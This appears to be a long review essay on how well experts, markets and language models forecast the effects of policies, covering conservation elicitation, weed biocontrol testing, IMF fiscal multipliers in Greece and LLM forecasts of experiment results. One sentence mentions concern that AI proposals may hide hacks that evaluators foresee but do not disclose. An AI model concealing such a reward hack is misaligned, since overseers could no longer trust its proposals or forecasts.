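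Hemming and colleagues report that a single round of discussion makes estimates more accurate. The main test of the full protocol was a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Its questions were about geopolitical events, and the organizers needed them to resolve soon enough to score. Discussion may help less with predicting a slow ecological effect, where none of the experts has seen how a similar case turned out.

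A careful elicitation procedure can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Lessons from using expert elicitation where scientific uncertainty is high* describes a structured exercise in which experts estimated how well various management actions worked for the malleefowl, an Australian bird. Their estimates were inconsistent with some of the field evidence. This exercise tests foresight about interventions more directly than the Saving our Species comparison does, because it concerns what the actions achieve.

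Experts can be wrong even about how many animals there are now. In 2014 an assessment listed the western ringtail possum as critically endangered, with a population thought to be 3,400 and falling. In *After expert elicitation*, Teale, Potts and colleagues (2025) walked survey lines at 41 sites and estimated that there were 21,811. They covered more than twice the area the species was thought to occupy, so their estimate included possums that nobody had looked for. Anyone choosing between rescue plans for such an animal needs a proper count before any forecast.

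### Testing insects before releasing them

Ecologists have a far better record when they choose insects to control weeds. Many weeds come from another continent and arrived without the insects that eat them. In weed biological control, researchers find those insects, bring them into quarantine and ask a regulator for permission to release them. Nobody can recall an insect once it has spread, so the regulator needs to know beforehand whether it will attack crops or native plants.

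Researchers test whether the insect will attack plants other than the weed by offering it other species. They start with the weed's closest relatives, which an insect that specializes in one plant is most likely to accept, and work outwards to more distant ones. In a no-choice test, they cage the insects with a single plant species and record whether they feed, lay eggs and produce young that survive to adulthood. In a choice test, the cage also contains the weed.

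Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 species released worldwide to control weeds. More than 99% had no known significant adverse effect on other plants, and about 92% of the recorded direct impacts were minimal or minor. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that some harm may have gone unnoticed, particularly to plants that few people study. But the safety record would be poor only if serious harm were many times more common than reported.

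A native plant's relatedness to the target weed is also a good predictor of whether a biological control species will use it. Pemberton (2000), in *Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control*, examined 117 control species established in the continental United States, Hawaii and the Caribbean. Fifteen of them used a total of 41 native plant species, 40 of which were close relatives of the target weeds.

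In the two worst exceptions, people could have predicted the harm from what was already known about the insects' diets. *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a European weevil released in North America in the late 1960s against musk thistle, went on to damage native thistles. Tests had already shown that it could develop on thistles from the same genus as the native ones, but the people who approved it placed little value on those plants. The cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* was very successful in Australia, which has no native cacti, where it destroyed introduced prickly pear. In 1957 it was released in the Caribbean, where native cacti grow, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native prickly pears. Suckling and Sforza say that regulators would not permit either introduction today.

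The tests work because they replace a forecast with an observation. Whether an insect can live on a certain plant is a narrow question that researchers can answer in a cage within about a generation, before anybody has to approve the release. The results also predict what happens in the field well, and most errors are on the side of caution. Caged insects sometimes eat plants they would ignore outdoors, so researchers may reject a safe species that would have controlled the weed. The published safety record doesn't include the weed control lost through these mistaken rejections.

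Cage tests reveal much less about how well an insect will control the weed, or how its arrival will affect animals that don't eat either plant. Two gall flies released in North America against spotted knapweed, *Urophora affinis* and *Urophora quadrifasciata*, kept to their target as intended. They became very numerous but did not control the weed, and deer mice began eating their larvae. *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations* (Pearson and Callaway, 2006) reports that mice testing positive for Sin Nombre virus, which can kill people, were more than three times as abundant where this food was available. Reviewers who checked only for direct harm to other plants would judge the flies safe.

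Pearson and Callaway concluded that an insect must suppress the weed enough to reduce its own numbers, so that it stops being a large supply of food for other animals. A regulator who follows this advice has to predict how the insect and the weed will affect each other over many years in the field, which is much harder than finding out what the insect eats.

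## IMF growth forecasts for countries cutting their budgets

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes its forecasts and often checks them afterwards, which few conservation agencies do. It lends to countries struggling to pay their debts or import bills. In return, the government agrees to a programme that often includes spending cuts and tax rises. IMF staff negotiate the programme and forecast how the economy will grow under it. The Executive Board, which represents the IMF's member countries, then decides whether to approve the loan.

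The Board has to predict an indirect effect of budget cuts. A government that lays off teachers saves their salaries at once, but the teachers then spend less in shops, which buy less, hire fewer people and pay less tax.

### The fiscal multiplier

The fiscal multiplier is how much a country's output changes for each unit of spending cuts or tax rises. With a multiplier of 0.5, cuts worth 1% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) reduce output by 0.5%. With a multiplier above 1, output falls by more than the amount cut.

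Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and a debt of 120, and its government cuts spending by 3. For every 1 of lost output, the government loses 0.4 through lower tax revenue and higher unemployment benefits.

| | No cut | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98.5 | 95.5 |
| Lost revenue and extra benefits | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Net saving | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Debt after a year | 120 | 117.6 | 118.8 |
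| Debt as a share of GDP | 120% | 119.4% | 124.4% |

The cut reduces the debt in both cases, but with the higher multiplier GDP shrinks faster than the debt does, so the debt ratio rises. In general, a cut lowers the ratio in its first year only if

multiplier < 1 / (debt ratio + revenue and benefits lost per unit of output)

For this country the limit is 1 / (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.625. A country with debt of 60% of GDP could cut its budget and see the ratio fall under any multiplier below 1. Two people who disagree about the multiplier may therefore disagree about whether an austerity plan will raise or lower the debt ratio.

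Delay makes the plan harder to judge. Even if output never recovers, the government still saves 1.2 every year. If we leave out interest and assume the debt would otherwise have stayed at 120, the debt-to-GDP ratio jumps to 124% in the first year and drops below 120% in the fifth. Someone who sees the first-year jump can't tell whether the plan has failed or needs more time.

### Forecast errors in 26 European economies

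Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested whether forecasters had underestimated the multiplier after the financial crisis. Both worked at the IMF, where Blanchard was chief economist. They took the IMF's forecasts from April 2010, when many European governments had just announced several years of cuts, and compared them with what happened in 26 economies over 2010 and 2011. They then fitted the equation

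growth error = α + β × planned cuts

The growth error is actual growth minus forecast growth, and planned cuts are measured as a percentage of GDP. If the forecasters had judged the effect of the cuts correctly, the size of a country's planned cuts would be unrelated to its forecast error, and β, the coefficient on planned cuts, would be zero. Blanchard and Leigh found a β of −1.095. For each additional 1% of GDP in planned cuts, output was about 1% lower than forecast. Differences in planned cuts accounted for half the variation in the errors.

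This coefficient measures the gap between the actual multiplier and the one forecasters assumed. The forecasters' models don't represent the multiplier as a single number, so Blanchard and Leigh estimated the assumed value at about 0.5, the average in IMF studies of earlier decades. They concluded that the actual multiplier was well above 1.

On average across the 26 economies, growth over the two years was only 0.2 percentage points higher than forecast. But the fitted line implies that the forecast was about 0.8 points too low for a country planning no cuts and 2.5 points too high for one planning cuts of 3% of GDP. Anyone who checked only the average error would have thought the forecasters understood the economy well, even though they had misjudged the effect of the budget cuts governments were deciding on. There was a similar problem in McCarthy's competition on extinction risk.

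Checking earlier forecasts would not have exposed the error either. For forecasts made between 1997 and 2008, the coefficient was close to zero (−0.077), but conditions had changed by 2010. Central banks normally soften the effect of budget cuts by lowering interest rates, but many rates were already near zero. Households and firms that could no longer borrow also had to spend less as soon as their incomes fell.

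A second opinion would have helped only a little, because the European Commission, the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries) and the Economist Intelligence Unit made the same kind of error. Their coefficients were smaller than the IMF's or about the same size.

### Other countries, other years and other causes

Critics suspected that a few extreme cases produced the result. The CPB, a Dutch government research institute, reports that the OECD thought the result depended on including Greece. When Blanchard and Leigh removed Greece and Germany, which had the largest planned budget changes, the coefficient shrank to −0.776 but remained statistically significant. When they excluded the five countries that had IMF programmes, it was −0.812.

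The result is less secure outside Europe. With ten more advanced economies in the sample, the coefficient was −0.538 and no longer significant. Much of this change came from a few unusual cases such as New Zealand, where an earthquake struck after the IMF had made its forecast. A method that gives such cases less weight produced −0.955. For 14 emerging economies, the coefficient was almost exactly zero. This is consistent with the idea that multipliers depend on conditions, since few of these countries had interest rates near zero. The difference is also a reason not to apply the European figure everywhere.

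Blanchard and Leigh also tested whether the countries planning the deepest cuts grew slowly for other reasons. The coefficient barely changed when they controlled for government debt, the market's view of default risk, weak banks, household debt or cuts by trading partners, using only information available when the IMF made its forecasts. Critics wanted them to control for later increases in borrowing costs as well, but the cuts may have caused some of those increases by slowing growth, so controlling for them would hide part of the cuts' effect. Actual cuts were also close to planned ones, at about 1.06 percentage points for each point planned, so the errors did not arise simply because governments with ambitious plans cut more than they had announced.

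Blanchard and Leigh's coefficient already includes any gain in investors' confidence from austerity, so the gain can't have been large enough, on average, to keep growth in line with the forecasts. Some economists had expected restored confidence to make up for much of the lost output, and Blanchard and Leigh accept that this may happen in some cases.

The link between planned cuts and errors in growth forecasts weakened over time, as critics had pointed out. The coefficient was −0.467 (not statistically significant) for forecasts made in 2011 and −0.357 (significant) for those made in 2012. The figures for these years were preliminary. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, or multipliers may have fallen as borrowing became easier. The coefficient can't distinguish between these explanations, because a gap of 0.4 between the true and assumed multipliers would appear whether the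 true multiplier was still 1.6 and forecasters had raised their assumption to 1.2, or the true multiplier had fallen to 0.9 and forecasters still assumed 0.5.

Blanchard and Leigh did not conclude that governments should avoid cuts. A country with a large debt may have to cut its budget whatever the multiplier is, but the multiplier affects how fast it should cut.

### Greece in 2010

In spring 2010, private lenders stopped financing the Greek government on terms it could afford. The other euro countries and the IMF agreed to lend it €110 billion. The IMF's share, €30 billion, was the largest loan it had ever made relative to a country's financial stake in the organization. The IMF staff report *Greece* (2013) compared the programme's projections with the actual results.

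| | Projected in May 2010 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, 2009 to 2012 | −5½% | −17% |
| Unemployment in 2012 | 15% | 25% |
| Improvement in the budget before interest, 2009 to 2011 | 7.7% of GDP | 8.1% of GDP |

The budget improved slightly more than planned, while output fell three times as far as projected. An overseer who judged recovery by the budget would have thought the programme was working. The government met its target partly by adding measures in 2011 once the first ones proved insufficient. The recession reduced tax revenue, so reaching the same target took more cuts, which deepened the recession.

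IMF staff reviewed the programme every few months but largely kept the original growth projections until the fifth review, in December 2011, so the regular feedback did little to improve the forecast before then.

The IMF's programme for Greece initially assumed a fiscal multiplier of 0.5. Staff had recognized that the damage would fall mainly on the domestic economy, because Greece traded relatively little and had no currency of its own to devalue. Later versions doubled the multiplier, which is direct evidence that forecasters learned in at least this case.

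After adjustment for the recession, the Greek budget improved by about 13% of GDP in 2010 and 2011. By a rough calculation, raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1 adds about 6.5 percentage points to the predicted fall in output, which could explain a little over half of the 11.5-point gap between projection and result. Raising it to 1.5 adds 13 points, more than the whole gap.

The IMF evaluation also lists other causes. Reforms that were supposed to raise productivity stalled, political turmoil damaged confidence, and European politicians talked openly about Greece leaving the euro. Private forecasters had predicted that output would shrink by 1.6% in 2011, while the programme had projected 2.6%. But the programme assumed a quick recovery from 2012, even though it expected Greek wages and prices to become competitive only slowly. The evaluators thought the recovery assumption was optimistic,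 and the problem was already visible when the forecast was made.

A better growth forecast might not have changed the Board's decision. The IMF's rules for very large loans required a high probability that the country could sustain its debt, and staff could not confirm this for Greece. The Board approved the loan anyway, after adding an exception for cases where refusing a loan could spread the crisis to other countries.

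A better forecast might have changed the terms. The evaluators concluded that Greece would have been better off reducing what it owed to private lenders at the start, but the other euro countries refused. The reduction came in March 2012, after many lenders had got their money out. *Fiscal Policy Relaxation in a Depressed Economy* reports that Greece's debt ratio still rose by 52.3 percentage points between 2010 and 2016, while its budget balance before interest payments improved by about 14% of GDP.

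The choice between spending cuts and tax rises may matter too. The evaluators suggested that the programme had relied too heavily on taxes, since excessive spending had caused the deficit. But Gechert and Rannenberg (2015) put the multipliers for government spending above 1 in a downturn, and those for taxes well below 1. If they are right, replacing tax rises with spending cuts would have deepened the recession in the short run.

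### Optimism in other programmes

Greece was an extreme case of a common error. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Growth and Adjustment Outcomes of IMF-Supported Programs*, part of an evaluation published in 2021, compared projections with results in 114 programmes. Growth fell short of the initial projection by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year under the IMF's ordinary loans and about half a point under its subsidized loans to low-income countries. In a quarter of the programmes with ordinary loans, the shortfall was more than 2.2 points a year.

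An IMF review in 2018 attributed about a quarter of the optimism to underestimating how much budget cuts and reductions in trade deficits would slow growth, and another quarter to errors about conditions abroad. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that assuming low multipliers contributed to the optimism in ordinary loans outside major crises, but found little sign of this in crisis programmes. It suggested that large, early cuts may have restored some confidence. The finding on crisis programmes seems to conflict with Blanchard and Leigh, who found the largest errors during a crisis. However, the samples differ, and many countries that borrow from the IMF are emerging economies, for which Blanchard and Leigh found no underestimation.

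Some of the optimism came from negotiation. IMF staff expected Latvia's output to fall by 6 to 8% in 2009, but the government thought this too pessimistic, and the two sides agreed to project a 5% fall. The Board therefore approved a programme whose forecast was more optimistic than the staff's own. Output fell by 14%. A government wants to promise voters that their sacrifices will be worthwhile, and IMF staff also have a reason to accept a high growth forecast, because it makes the country's debt look easier to sustain.

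Better economics can't remove this kind of bias. The Board could correct the average by subtracting 1.3 points from every projection, but negotiators might then agree on higher figures to compensate. A more direct remedy would be to ask staff for a private forecast before negotiations begin.

Board members would also find it hard to check the multiplier themselves. The same evaluation, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Growth and Adjustment in IMF-Supported Programs* (2021), concludes that staff generally followed guidance that sorts countries into broad groups with similar multipliers. Staff rarely discussed the multiplier in programme documents and seem to have adapted it little to each country.

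In September 2026 the IMF's Board finished reviewing programmes from 2018 to 2024. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reports that the IMF has promised to make more use of alternative scenarios and regular comparisons with the original targets in future programmes, and to assess programmes more systematically when they end. These measures would give the Board a better record for judging calibration, but it is unclear whether projections will become less optimistic. The Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026) reports that speakers at a panel in April described persistent gaps between the IMF's research on multipliers and growth and what its programmes assume.

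Most of the Board's directors also supported earlier budget cuts where feasible, though several warned against making this a general rule. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* (2026) objected that large cuts made all at once would hurt ordinary people. Early cuts also leave less time to learn from the first results. If the multiplier is uncertain, a government that spreads its cuts over several years can adjust the later ones, but it has to borrow more in the meantime. In Greece, slower cuts would have required more than the €110 billion that lenders offered.

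### Growth without the programme

The 17% fall in Greek output shows that the forecast was wrong, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the programme. The IMF evaluators argue that if Greece had defaulted, it would have had to balance its budget, excluding interest payments, from the second half of 2010, because nobody would have lent it the difference. The deficit excluding interest was 10.5% of GDP in 2009, and closing it within months would probably have caused an even deeper recession. The IMF has a stake in this conclusion, though the arithmetic behind it is hard to dispute.

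Default was one alternative to the programme, but the lenders could also have reduced the debt at once, or lent more and allowed slower cuts. The programme might look better than default but worse than either of these. Once a policy is approved, people see only its results, which aren't enough to establish how the alternatives would have gone.

Comparing borrowers with other countries can also mislead, because governments turn to the IMF when they are already in trouble, so their economies would probably have done worse than average anyway. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office compared growth during programmes with a benchmark based on each country's past growth and on conditions abroad. In the typical crisis programme, growth was 3.5 percentage points below the benchmark. But the benchmark doesn't account for the problems that led the country to borrow, and the office warns against reading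 it as an estimate of what growth would have been without the IMF.

Researchers can better estimate the effect of help by comparing changes in growth. If growth rises from 2% to 5% in countries that receive help and from 2% to 3% in similar countries that don't, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that growth in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *The Role of Budget Support in Growth and Adjustment* uses it to study money paid directly into government budgets in low-income countries with IMF programmes, and estimates that this support raised growth by 3.4 percentage points. The estimate covers only programmes that countries completed. Countries whose programmes went off track had particularly poor growth, so leaving them out may make the support look more effective than it was.

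A fair test would require choosing at random which countries cut their budgets, and no government would agree to that. Researchers can randomly assign smaller policies that affect individual people, then compare the forecast effect with the measured one.

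## Forecasts of policy experiments by people and language models

In a randomized experiment, researchers choose at random who receives a policy. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the difference in their later outcomes estimates the treatment effect. People can predict this effect before anyone measures it, and researchers can then check the predictions against the estimate instead of arguing about what would have happened without the policy.

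*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and counted how many were returned. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets without money and 66% of wallets containing $94. The actual figures were 39% and 66%. The economists were right about the wallets with money, but they expected the money to lower the return rate by 3 percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27.

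In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding request on the website Manifund, the economist David Rhys Bernard distinguishes state forecasts, which predict what the world will look like, from impact forecasts, which predict the difference an action makes. Most forecasting research has dealt with state forecasts, but an overseer mainly needs impact forecasts.

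### A hundred projects

A large collection of impact forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and ask visitors to predict its results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed the first 100 projects, which researchers posted between 2020 and 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts.

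Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in a study's field made no difference, much as seniority didn't make McBride's ecologists more accurate. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than the rest. Repeat forecasters outside the panel had no such advantage, so practice alone doesn't explain the panel's accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt also identified a small group of "superforecasters" who were accurate across many studies.

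Confident forecasters were less accurate than hesitant ones. Vivalt (2025), who tracked individuals across studies, attributes this to some people being overconfident. The finding is therefore mainly a reason to trust confident forecasters less. It doesn't show that a given forecaster is less accurate on the questions where they feel surest.

Forecasters may remain too optimistic even after hearing of disappointing earlier results. Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to predict the effects of a field intervention. They told a randomly chosen subset that a pilot had found no effect. Both groups were far too optimistic, and knowing about the pilot made no detectable difference. Pilots are often small, so forecasters have some reason to give their results less weight, but not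 to ignore them.

### Predicting no effect at all

A group's forecasts can be informative and still be less accurate than always predicting "no effect". *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared the predictions of 640 professionals with those of simple rules. Three of the five sets of predictions concerned nudges, which are small changes to how a choice or message is presented. For these, the simple rule was that every nudge has zero effect.

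| What the nudges were meant to increase | Average prediction | Average result | Squared error of the scientists | Squared error of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits per week | 2.5 | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Flu vaccinations per 100 people | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Various behaviours, in percentage points | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

The last row covers trials by two American "nudge units", teams that design such messages for governments. Even forecasters who had run more than five trials of this kind overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points.

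Bowen scored each scientist separately. Averaging the scientists' forecasts would have removed much of the error but, as with the ornithologists, not their shared bias. That bias alone gives a squared error of 2.32² = 5.4 for the gym, 2.41² = 5.8 for the vaccine and 3.37² = 11.4 for the nudge units. Even the average of a very large crowd would therefore have been less accurate than a prediction of zero in all three cases, though only narrowly for the vaccine, where the estimate of the bias is also very uncertain.

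DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts towards realistic values and giving more weight to people with good forecasting records. But it is hard to know how much to shrink them. The average result was 47% of the average prediction for the vaccine messages, 32% for the nudge units and 7% for the gym. An overseer who had learned from the vaccine study to halve every forecast would have expected the gym nudges to add 1.25 visits a week, more than seven times the actual figure.

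An overseer who always predicts zero effect has a reason to refuse every intervention. Yet the text messages raised vaccination by about 2 people per hundred, which could well be worth the price of a text. Predicting zero also doesn't help an overseer choose which of 22 messages to send. Forecasters who exaggerate every option's effect by the same proportion can still rank the options correctly.

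### Choosing the better of two policies

Otis, in *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, tested how well academics can rank policies. He collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 experts about seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, which tested interventions as varied as psychotherapy and providing information. When comparing two policies on one outcome, 65% of individual experts picked the policy that turned out to have the larger effect. The average forecast of 30 experts was correct 86% of the time.

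By a rough calculation, averaging 30 experts would raise accuracy from 65% to about 98% if their errors were independent. The calculation assumes that every pair of policies is equally hard to separate and that each expert's error is normally distributed. An expert is then right 65% of the time if the true difference between two policies is 0.385 times the standard deviation of the error in the expert's comparison. Averaging 30 experts divides that standard deviation by √30, so the true difference becomes 0.385 × 5.48 = 2.11 times the new standard deviation, which gives the 98%. The crowd's actual accuracy is lower, partly because experts share some of their errors. The experiments also measure effects imperfectly, so the experts were sometimes right when the measured order was wrong.

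*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) compares forecasts with the results of an experiment in which people earned points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. The researchers varied what people received for doing so. Experts saw the results for three payment schemes and predicted 15 others. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and were more accurate than those of 96% of the individual experts. Experts as a group were more accurate than students and online workers, but were no better at ranking the treatments. An overseer who only needs to know which of several options is best may therefore not need specialists.

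The same experts overestimated the importance of psychology. When the researchers paid people two weeks late, effort fell by 25 points out of about 2,000, while the economists had predicted 71. Bowen found that drawing a straight line between the three known results, as if only the amount of money mattered, predicted effort at least as well as the typical economist did.

Evans and colleagues examined 104 papers that collected forecasts of research results. For choosing between policies, some ways of combining forecasts beat guessing and others did not, and they describe forecasters' performance on certain tasks as weak to moderate. These findings are less encouraging than Otis's, which come from seven experiments. Averaging is still the best-supported way in this literature to improve people's forecasts, so an organization that can get ten opinions on a proposal should average them rather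 than rely on one.

### Anchors, payments and markets

Ordinary people can also learn to forecast better. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The households predicted both the treatment effects and the average outcomes far less accurately than the economists did. Giving households a well-calibrated number to start from improved their predictions about as much as having a university education, and so did paying them for accuracy. People who reasoned in a structured way also did better, but they may have been more careful forecasters to begin with. None of this made the public as accurate as the economists.

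The starting figure helped because it was a good one. Organizers of structured elicitation in conservation withhold such figures at first so that experts don't all copy them. A bad starting figure would presumably give everyone the same error, and for a new kind of intervention, perhaps nobody knows what a good one is.

Prediction markets seem slightly more accurate than surveys. Evans and colleagues looked at forecasts of whether a published finding would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The outcomes had a correlation of 0.54 with market prices and 0.47 with average survey answers. Repeating a study settles a bet quickly, but a bet on a policy's effect can be settled only if somebody runs an experiment. That can't happen if the policy is refused, or if it is approved for everyone and there is no comparison group. MONA's designers also worried that a high price may reflect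 a hack that traders can foresee and have no reason to disclose.

### Effects that take years

Most of these experiments measured effects within weeks or months. Bernard recruited 511 experienced forecasters, academics and members of the public to predict the short-run and long-run results of seven experiments that each followed people for at least five years. In an update on Manifund, he reports that both the forecasters and the academics did better than the public. The forecasters beat the academics on a score based on the whole range of their predictions, but not on the accuracy of their best guesses. They were better at judging how wrong they might be, although all three groups were overconfident.

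Neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard also gave some participants, chosen at random, forecasting advice or more detail about the intervention and its setting, and found no evidence that either made them more accurate. In the German study, by contrast, the households received a number. Forecasters given advice or background still have to work out the size of an effect themselves, which is the step people get wrong.

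Bernard's *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines how quickly forecasts get worse with delay. It uses statistical forecasts, not human ones, and models each forecast as the true effect plus noise that grows with the time horizon. Forecasts of later effects therefore need a larger discount, of the same kind as the one for the optimizer's curse. If true effects average zero and have a variance of 1, an effect of 1 forecast for next year, with a noise variance of 0.5, should be discounted to 0.67. An effect of 3 forecast for ten years' time should be discounted to 1 if the noise variance has risen to 2, but to 0.33 if it has risen to 8. The overseer should prefer the slow policy if the variance is 2 and the quick one if it is 8.

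Bernard found that the noise increased gradually with delay, which suggests that accuracy falls too slowly to justify an overseer ignoring distant effects. It is much less certain whether people's forecasts deteriorate at the same rate.

Early results can overstate or understate a policy's later effects. Vivalt helped run an American study that paid people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients reported better well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but there was no significant difference after that. Someone who checked the forecast after twelve months would have recorded a success. In *Estimating Long-Term Treatment Effects Without Long-Term Outcome Data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang used early outcomes from nine experiments in poorer countries to estimate later effects, and the estimates tended to be too low. An overseer who has to decide before the policy starts doesn't have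 even these early outcomes.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model can forecast an experiment's results by simulating its participants. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a series of imaginary Americans who had read the materials given to each group. They used the difference between the groups' simulated answers as the predicted effect. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects.

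The published version, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), reports largely the same finding. It covers 469 effects from 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. On 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once), GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the actual results than they did on the survey experiments, but the correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

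Predictions can correlate highly with results and still have large errors, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes, as people do. The effects in survey experiments are also about as immediate as an intervention's effects can be, since participants read something and then answer questions about it.

Training language models on past experiments can make such simulations more realistic. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies the models had not seen, the best model's answers matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before training. This measures how well a model imitates people's responses, which can improve without the model getting better at predicting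 a treatment's effect.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models to predict effects directly, without simulating participants. The models read the plan that researchers had registered before each experiment and gave a best estimate with a range. Vivalt compared their estimates with 1,459 reported effects from 36 papers released in 2026, nearly all on randomized experiments. The topics included school phone bans, HIV medication, job seekers and an online shop's prices.

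To compare such different outcomes, Vivalt expressed each effect in standard deviations of the outcome. The table gives typical errors on the newest results, from May 2026 onwards, after subtracting the noise in the experiments' measurements. Each error is the square root of the average squared error that Vivalt reports.

| Source of the forecast | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
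| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 0.16 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.18 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.20 |

So the models forecast more accurately than the rule that outperformed Bowen's behavioural scientists. They also exaggerated only mildly. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 higher, the reported effect was about 0.086 higher on average. But the last row of the table also shows the typical size of the effects, and an error of 0.12 is large compared with an effect of 0.20. An overseer could use these forecasts to pick out promising policies but would still be wrong fairly often about whether a small effect was worth having.

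Vivalt asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models gave ranges that contained it 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 49% to 65% for McBride's ecologists. A few papers accounted for much of the models' total error, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. An overseer could therefore approve proposals with narrow ranges based on the forecast and ask for a trial of the others.

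Asking the same model again adds very little. Repeated requests produced forecasts with an average correlation of 97%, and two alternative prompts, one of which told the models to consider the relevant literature, did not consistently improve the forecasts. An overseer who wants a second opinion on an AI's proposal should therefore not ask another copy of the same AI. If both copies overrate the same kind of action, the second copy's forecast will look like independent support.

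### Had the models already seen the results?

A language model can appear to predict a result that was in its training data. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for this by separately analyzing studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlations remained high.

Vivalt used only papers released after each model's cut-off date and excluded any whose results had leaked earlier, even partially, in seminar abstracts, slides or press coverage. The models had no internet access and had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers that passed the screening but recalled some from the excluded papers, so without the screening, some forecasts could have relied on memory. When Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had predicted best, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

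The older models may provide the most convincing evidence that leaks don't explain Astra's accuracy. The training data for Claude Opus 4.6 end in August 2025, yet it was almost as accurate as Astra on results that came out at least nine months later. If Astra's accuracy came from leaks in early 2026, Opus 4.6 should have done much worse.

Some of the plans contained strong hints. In the newest sample, 611 of the 862 questions came from three papers whose plans described findings from a pilot. For instance, a plan for an experiment on nursing home admissions gave the racial differences measured in the pilot. Vivalt gave each paper equal weight, so these three did not dominate the results, and leaving them out hardly changed the models' advantage. It is also fair for the models to use pilot results, because an overseer could often have them too.

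A more serious limitation is that many of the planned effects couldn't be scored. Vivalt's procedure drew 14,103 questions from the plans, but only about a tenth reached the final sample, mostly because the papers contained no single number that answered the rest. Nobody knows how well the models would have predicted outcomes that researchers planned to measure but didn't report. Well-documented experiments may also be easier to predict. The models tended to do better when the plan was longer, which could mean that detail helps or that researchers write more about simpler interventions.

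### Forecasting events

In tournaments about world events, the strongest AI systems match or nearly match very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

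Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection, which is sound, is that the institute has to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

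In contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, professional forecasters scored higher than the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Their lead was statistically significant in three of those quarters and wider at the end of the period than at the start. They were still ahead of individual bots on the site's more recent leaderboard.

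Whoever is right, these are state forecasts. Someone forecasting interest rates can use a long data series and often a market price, but neither exists for a proposal that nobody has tried. Vivalt's results are therefore better evidence of how much language models could help an overseer.

### People with an AI assistant

If an overseer keeps the final decision, the forecast has to improve the overseer's own judgement. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), an experiment in which 991 people answered questions about future events. Some could consult an assistant told to reason like a superforecaster, while others had one told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Both groups were about a quarter more accurate than a control group, which had a weaker model that offered no predictions.

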